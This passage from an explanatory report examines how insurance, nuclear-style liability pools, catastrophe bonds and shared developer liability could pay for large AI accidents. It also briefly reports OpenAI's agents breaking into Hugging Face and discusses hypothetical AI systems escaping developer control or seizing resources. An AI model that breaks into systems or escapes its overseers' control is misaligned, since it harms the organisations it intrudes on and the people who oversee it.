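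The average use of AI may also be getting safer. AIUC estimates that reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80 per cent over the period. The data are noisy and cover only three years. They also do not measure the severity of the worst incidents, which Trout and colleagues think is increasing.

### What the cyber market failed to do

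Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, use the same precedent as a warning in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Trout and colleagues draw on their work to argue that cyber insurers kept incident data to themselves, struggled to agree on minimum security measures, and wrote policies that varied so much that customers found it hard to compare them. They also cite an earlier study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods as evidence that insurers sometimes helped customers bury information that could be used against them in lawsuits, which protected those customers but stopped others from learning from the incidents.

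Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier if they had agreed to require it. When ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021, many customers still lacked it, and premiums rose abruptly.

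The size of the cyber insurance market is also a poor measure of how much of the risk it covers. In the average breach at a business with cyber insurance, the policy pays only 28 per cent of the loss. Estimates of the insured share of all cyber losses range from 1 to 10 per cent. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, so much of the cover depends on companies that can withdraw at the next renewal, as reinsurers did after September 11. Many policies also exclude or limit cover for losses from warlike attacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

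The highest limits that specialist insurers offer for AI risks are $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic's copyright settlement was at least 30 times the top limit. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, more than twice the top limit, over allegedly false statements in Google's AI search summaries.

Trout and colleagues think large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But they expect private insurers to offer only limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to $50 billion, and almost none above that. This prediction of limited cover is more persuasive than their warnings about silent cover, because a company that sells AI insurance has little to gain from saying insurers cannot handle the largest losses.

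Abraham and Sharkey's optimism is probably justified for ordinary claims, such as a chatbot's false promise or an injury caused by a faulty machine. The cyber precedent supports it much less for catastrophes. As cyber insurance grew into a large business, insurers kept limits low and excluded many of the events that could hurt all their customers at once, and AI insurers have begun by doing the same.

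## Proposals for a public backstop for AI liability

When an AI accident costs more than the developer and its insurers can pay, the victims bear the rest unless a government helps them. Researchers have proposed several plans for deciding in advance who would pay. Most of these plans borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to divide up the cost of nuclear accidents. Price-Anderson is closer to an AI developer's position than the terrorism schemes are, because it deals with an industry that might itself injure the public, whereas those schemes protect businesses from outside attackers.

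### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, Congress generally thought that electricity companies would not build reactors if a single accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act therefore limits what reactor owners owe and is meant to ensure that money is available up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the law does this.

Each nuclear site must carry as much liability insurance as insurers will sell, currently $500 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site at about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise the total from insurers and owners to about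 $16.3 billion.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. Insurers pay $500 million, and all reactor owners, including those who did nothing wrong, pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so this would take two years to collect. The full $158 million per reactor would take more than six.

The reactor's owner has to accept all liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Families near the plant therefore know whom to sue and have much less to prove.

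The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has yet cost enough to require other reactor owners to contribute.

Congress has to decide whether to provide more money above the limit. Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying the third layer, which overstates what the government has promised. For large reactors, the Act sets out a procedure for Congress to follow but doesn't provide a source of money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, so about half of a similar loss would be covered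 only if Congress voted to pay for it.

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because reactor owners do not have to insure the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office measured the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the limit, which was then about $10 billion. It concluded that the subsidy was probably less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant. An article in Regulation (2002) counted the Act among many implicit subsidies to nuclear power that were together worth tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

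The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the limit. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the missing cover would be worth $740,000 per reactor per year, before any charge for capital. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $7.4 million. The low official estimate is plausible, but a few decades without such an accident cannot confirm it.

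### Copying the layers

The plan that has drawn the most attention is in a July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. Its 37 authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, though they do not all endorse every claim. Private insurers would pay first, then developers through their own mutual, perhaps supplemented by catastrophe bonds. The government would pay for losses above that, and in return it could demand premiums, security measures and more openness.

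CSIS summarises the plan as about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the report itself, $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, and the proportions of the AI layers are described as illustrative. The report does say that private markets could just about absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions. Even $500 million is more than the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has.

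CSIS would keep the same order of payment and build the scheme in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and insurance regulators would map which losses businesses can no longer insure. This would give Congress some basis for deciding how much developers should bear and where federal money should start. The backstop would have a cost even if it never paid, because a promise to pay is valuable even in years without a disaster, as the free federal cover for terrorism shows, and insurers would take risks that they would otherwise avoid. CSIS therefore understates the cost when it argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turned out to cope by themselves.

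Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest that the Treasury could prepare cheaply by extending its yearly exercise on imaginary terrorist attacks to AI disasters. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and its exercises have included an imaginary attack on nuclear plants with losses of more than $240 billion. An AI exercise would show which insurers had promised to pay for the same disaster, which many of them do not know, though it would not show how likely such a disaster is.

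*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three layers, but the middle one covers different losses. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme losses. This seems a poor use of a pool, because recurring losses are the ones private insurers handle best. A pool would be more useful for losses too big for insurers but not big enough to need taxpayers' money.

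The nuclear rule requires reactor owners to buy the most cover available instead of a fixed amount, which is an advantage for any plan that makes insurance compulsory. If Congress required AI developers to buy $5 billion of cover and nobody would sell it, insurers' refusal would in effect ban AI development. Under a rule like the nuclear one, the required amount would start at the few hundred million dollars that developers can buy now and rise as the market grew.

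In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. CSIS describes the purpose as speeding up adoption. The main American proposals also try to make developers more careful, which is harder.

### Asking experts to set the price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government in advance and that the government pay the damages. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. If experts thought a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million, and if they put the chance at 1 in 10,000, it would be $10 million.

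The government would get these probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout wants to reward honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method devised by the psychologist Drazen Prelec. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts as a group predicted.

If 30 per cent of the experts say that the risk is above 1 in 1,000, when on average they had expected only 20 per cent to say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The method works because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so they see their honest answer as the one most likely to prove more common than predicted. This holds only if they also expect most of the others to be honest.

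Developers would have a reason to report low risks. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, impose fines for collusion and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. These rules might well produce honest answers, but the answers could still be wrong. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while a tenth gave 25 per cent or more. A fee based on the higher figure would be at least five times as large as one based on the median.

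The basis for the fee is another weakness. Trout criticises the fees that the government once charged nuclear plants for its indemnity because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave the owner no reason to run it more safely. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for efficiency. A developer that spent heavily on safety would pay the same as a careless rival that used as much computing, unless the survey also rated each company separately.

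Safety research could still lower the fee for everyone, by persuading experts that models of a given size had become less dangerous. Each developer would then prefer to let the others pay for the research. Trout's answer is to spend the fees on matching grants. Under the formula, a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the contributions from each developer. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project receives only that $4 million. The grant therefore favours research that several developers find useful. It also gives them a reason to disguise one company's contribution as several, so the government would have to police it.

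### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a backstop in which the government pays nothing. The developer that caused a disaster would pay first, normally until it had nothing left, and the other leading developers would have to cover the remaining damages. State guaranty funds in the United States work similarly by making solvent insurers help pay the claims of one that has failed.

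The aim is partly to compensate victims and partly to make developers watch each other. A company that might have to pay for a rival's disaster has a reason to share its safety tools and to press the rival to use them. Friedman suggests that the law might need to exempt developers from competition rules so that they could make agreements about safety.

Each company's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman would estimate from its computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure how big a company is, so a careful large company would pay more than a reckless start-up, and the formula would do little to reward care. Most of the pressure to be careful would have to come from the companies' fear of each other's mistakes.

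Friedman also considers rescuing the responsible developer before it runs out of money, for example if it was close to a major advance in safety. The other developers' payments could then be loans to it. This exception would be risky because every developer in trouble would claim to be indispensable.

### Selling the risk to investors

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds would lose some or all of their money after a defined AI disaster. Developers with better safety ratings would pay investors less.

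Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year, and would demand that amount plus another four to six times as much in return. Developers would therefore pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

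At the same price, $20 billion of bonds would cost developers $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Investors would also have reason to ask for a higher return than on hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of the technology shares they own. Some could offset that loss by betting against those shares, but that costs money too.

The bonds might be more useful for what they reveal about the risk. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody buys them at a plausible price, the danger may be greater than developers or regulators think. A lack of buyers may also just mean that investors cannot judge the risk. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and that someone would still have to assess the risk before selling a bond.

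### A $100 billion accident

Trout and colleagues imagine a disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage, without saying exactly what happens. The table divides the cost in two ways. One column uses nuclear-style layers, based on an assumed $500 million of private insurance and a $20 billion developers' pool. The other shows the split under the terrorism programme's formula if insurers earned $1 billion in AI premiums the year before and policies cover the whole loss. Under that formula, insurers pay a deductible of 20 per cent of premiums, and the federal government pays 80 per cent of the loss above it.

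| Who pays | Nuclear-style layers ($bn) | Terrorism formula ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | 0.5 | 20.2 |
| Developers' pool | 20.0 | 0 |
| Government | 79.5 | 79.8 |

The government pays about $80 billion either way. Under the terrorism formula, insurers have a deductible of only $200 million, but they also owe a fifth of the remaining $99.8 billion, so one accident would cost them 20 years' worth of AI premiums. Few insurers would sell coverage on those terms unless the law required it, and even then they could charge a price that hardly anyone would pay.

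The assumption that policies cover the whole loss is also very generous. If they covered only $5 billion of it, insurers would pay about $1.2 billion and the Treasury $3.8 billion. Victims would bear the other $95 billion, because a backstop for insurers doesn't cover uninsured losses.

If an AI programme copied the terrorism programme's recoupment rules, the Treasury would not have to recover its $80 billion through a surcharge, because insurers would have paid a hundred times the industry retention of around $200 million. The government could still choose to recover the money, but it would have to work out whom to charge.

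Trout and colleagues warn that such a disaster could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers would stop covering AI and businesses would stop using it. None of the layers would pay for that lost output. A backstop might prevent some of the loss by keeping insurance available, but restoring terrorism cover in 2002 had little measurable effect on construction, which weakens this argument.

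### Who would have a reason to be careful?

The two columns differ in which companies have a reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It saves society an average of $100 million a year, so the developer ought to adopt it. The next table shows who would gain from it, assuming five equal developers with $50 billion each and ignoring the first $500 million of insurance.

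| Arrangement | Yearly saving for the developer | Yearly saving for others who could press it to act |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $50m | None |
| Nuclear-style pool with a liability limit | $4m | $16m for the other four developers |
| Terrorism formula with no liability for the developer | None, unless its own premium falls | $20m for insurers |
| Friedman's shared liability | $50m | $50m for the other four developers |

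With no scheme, the developer is judgment-proof for half of the damage but still has $50 billion to lose, which is enough to make the measure worth buying. The nuclear-style pool cuts the developer's potential loss to $4 billion, so it would no longer adopt the measure alone, although all five developers would gain if they required each other to adopt it. A start-up with only $1 billion would have little to lose even without the pool, so joining one that could inspect it might be an improvement.

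The pool also has no financial reason to limit damage beyond the amount it holds, since it would pay $20 billion whether the damage was $25 billion or $100 billion. Insurers under the terrorism formula would owe 20 cents of every extra dollar of damage, so they would want developers to limit the damage as well as prevent the accident. But most of their customers would be businesses that use AI, and those businesses may have no influence over how Anthropic or Google trains a model.

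*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation keeps profits private while the public takes the losses. It says few scholars support fully state-funded schemes unless the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Defenders reply, as they do for other disasters, that the government would help the victims anyway, so it should charge developers beforehand and set conditions. Trout and colleagues add that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit.

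That reply justifies charging developers, but not limiting their liability. If the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster were 1 in 1,000, the fair premium for the government's $80 billion layer would be $80 million a year, before any charge for uncertainty. At 1 in 100, it would be $800 million. Developers will argue for the lower figure, and a government that wants a thriving AI industry may be inclined to accept it. It would be safer to make the responsible developer pay as much as it could before the pool or the government paid anything. That would preserve the $50 million saving in the example even if the government set its premium badly.

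Such a rule would be hard to keep after an accident. Less than two weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage. A large AI developer would have a similar case for a rescue, particularly if hospitals and banks relied on its models.

### Deciding what counts

A nuclear accident is fairly easy to recognise. CSIS points out that there are fewer than about a hundred reactors, all in known locations and supervised by one agency. But the losses from a faulty AI model could be scattered across thousands of businesses.

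Insurers and their customers have already spent years in court over whether a cyberattack counts as an act of war. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey appeal court sided with Merck in 2023, reasoning that the exclusion applied only to military action. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

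An AI backstop could produce worse disputes. Suppose criminals use a model to write malware, buy stolen passwords from someone else and shut down a chain of hospitals. The attack might have happened without AI, but later or on a smaller scale. Under the terrorism law, officials at least have a particular motive to look for, but an AI accident may not involve anyone who meant harm.

CSIS wants the law to specify the kind of model failure that qualifies, the minimum loss and the official who decides. This would help, but a precise definition may not cover the disaster that happens, and a loose one leaves the decision to a minister under pressure. Reti and Weil face the same choice with their bonds, which could pay after a court judgment or, more quickly but less accurately, after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. They suggest setting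 the money aside when the event occurs and paying it out once a court confirms who is liable.

A scheme that pays a developer's legal liabilities can use a less precise definition of "AI catastrophe". If a court orders the developer to pay $30 billion, it doesn't much matter whether the event meets that definition. Friedman's plan works this way, as does much of the nuclear scheme. But courts then face the difficult question of whether the developer was at fault. Friedman concedes that if courts rarely hold developers liable, their rivals will have little to fear.

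Nobody yet knows how often courts would. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of their actions and $100 million of computing power to improve the wider community's defences. OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own but, according to CSIS, had not agreed to either request.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that lawmakers should copy the nuclear rule and assign liability clearly, making developers alone liable for the catastrophes the scheme covers, whether or not they were careless. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and insurers could focus on how likely an accident was rather than how a jury might see it. The rule would be less fair if, for example, a hospital had ignored the developer's warnings, but the law could let the developer recover money from the hospital.

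### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

A $20 billion pool would cost the owners of 95 reactors about $210 million per reactor. The same pool would cost five AI developers $4 billion each. If one of them caused the disaster and went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each.

The industry could probably afford $20 billion in a good year. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend some $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so this would be about 5 per cent of one year's spending. But developers would receive the bill after a disaster, just as their income fell. Customers might stop using every company's models, governments might shut some of them down, and lenders would want their money back.

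Nuclear operators have a similar problem. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, including those that had worked properly. The American scheme spreads payments over several years to protect the owners, so victims have to wait unless somebody advances the money. An AI pool could also spread developers' payments over several years and use a government loan to compensate victims sooner. The pool would then depend on the state from the first day, but the developers would have to repay the loan.

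Collecting premiums in advance, as Pool Re does, would avoid relying on developers to pay after a disaster. Five developers paying $400 million each per year would take ten years to build a $20 billion fund, ignoring investment returns, and AI may change too quickly for that. Companies could also enter the industry after others had filled the fund, and a national pool would struggle to charge a foreign developer whose model people could download for free.

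Friedman's plan would depend even more on the surviving developers. After the $100 billion accident, the responsible developer would hand over its $50 billion and the other four would owe $12.5 billion each. They could pay if they were still worth $50 billion each, but if the accident had cut their value by four-fifths, to $10 billion, the plan would bankrupt the whole industry. Limiting each company's contribution would prevent this but leave a shortfall for the government to cover.

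### Would insurers make AI safer?

Most of these plans rely on insurers, or a mutual acting like one, to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers will do this properly only if they have a lot of their own money at risk. It proposes requiring developers to buy large amounts of cover for specified catastrophes and barring them from using a captive that insures only its owner. It also warns that a badly designed programme could create severe moral hazard.

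Some history supports Trout and colleagues. Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Insurers' inspectors worked in American factories while injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Anaesthetists used insurers' records of malpractice claims to develop safer practices, and their premiums fell. Insurers probably helped in each case, but machinery, medicine and the law were improving too, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed.

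Cyber insurance is the more recent example, and it reflects less well on insurers. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance more attacks. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practice or merely help their customers avoid liability.

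Insurers that cover developers may do better, because they would have only a handful of customers and could study each one closely, as nuclear insurers do. A mutual's owners would also understand the technology. But they would share an interest in low standards if the government paid for most of the damage, and as competitors they might be reluctant to show each other their work.

Outside insurers may not have enough information about a model to judge its risks. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it can find software flaws. Gallagher Re concluded, in an analysis cited by CSIS, that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models, such as tests of how much they help someone make a biological weapon. This is one of the better arguments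 for involving the state, because a private insurer could not run those tests itself. The government would also then be doing the most important part of the inspection.

Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation, and for catastrophes it seems unlikely to. An insurer with $500 million at stake in a $100 billion disaster bears 0.5% of the cost, which is probably too little to give it enough incentive to protect everyone else.

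### When nobody is left to pay

Some proponents of these proposals worry about disasters that would kill most of humanity. No pool could pay for one, and Trout notes that governments would be judgment-proof too. A developer that feared only lawsuits would have no financial reason to prevent such a disaster, since nobody would be left to sue it.

Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the bond proposal, has suggested making developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage before anyone stops it. If a court found that there had been a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it could add $100 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for part of the risk it had taken, even though the disaster had not happened.

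Trout doubts that this would work. Juries would have to guess at the probability, the damages might be unconstitutional, and the most dangerous systems might not cause any small accidents first. A developer might also choose to spend its money on good lawyers rather than on safety research.

Developers would pay a fee for each training run before anything goes wrong, so the scheme would not depend on a near miss. Setting the fee would still rely on experts' guesses, which differ enormously for extinction, and there is no sensible figure for the damage. The government would have to choose a fee high enough to change developers' behaviour, which makes it more like a tax on dangerous research than an insurance premium. The money could fund work on prevention, but not compensation.
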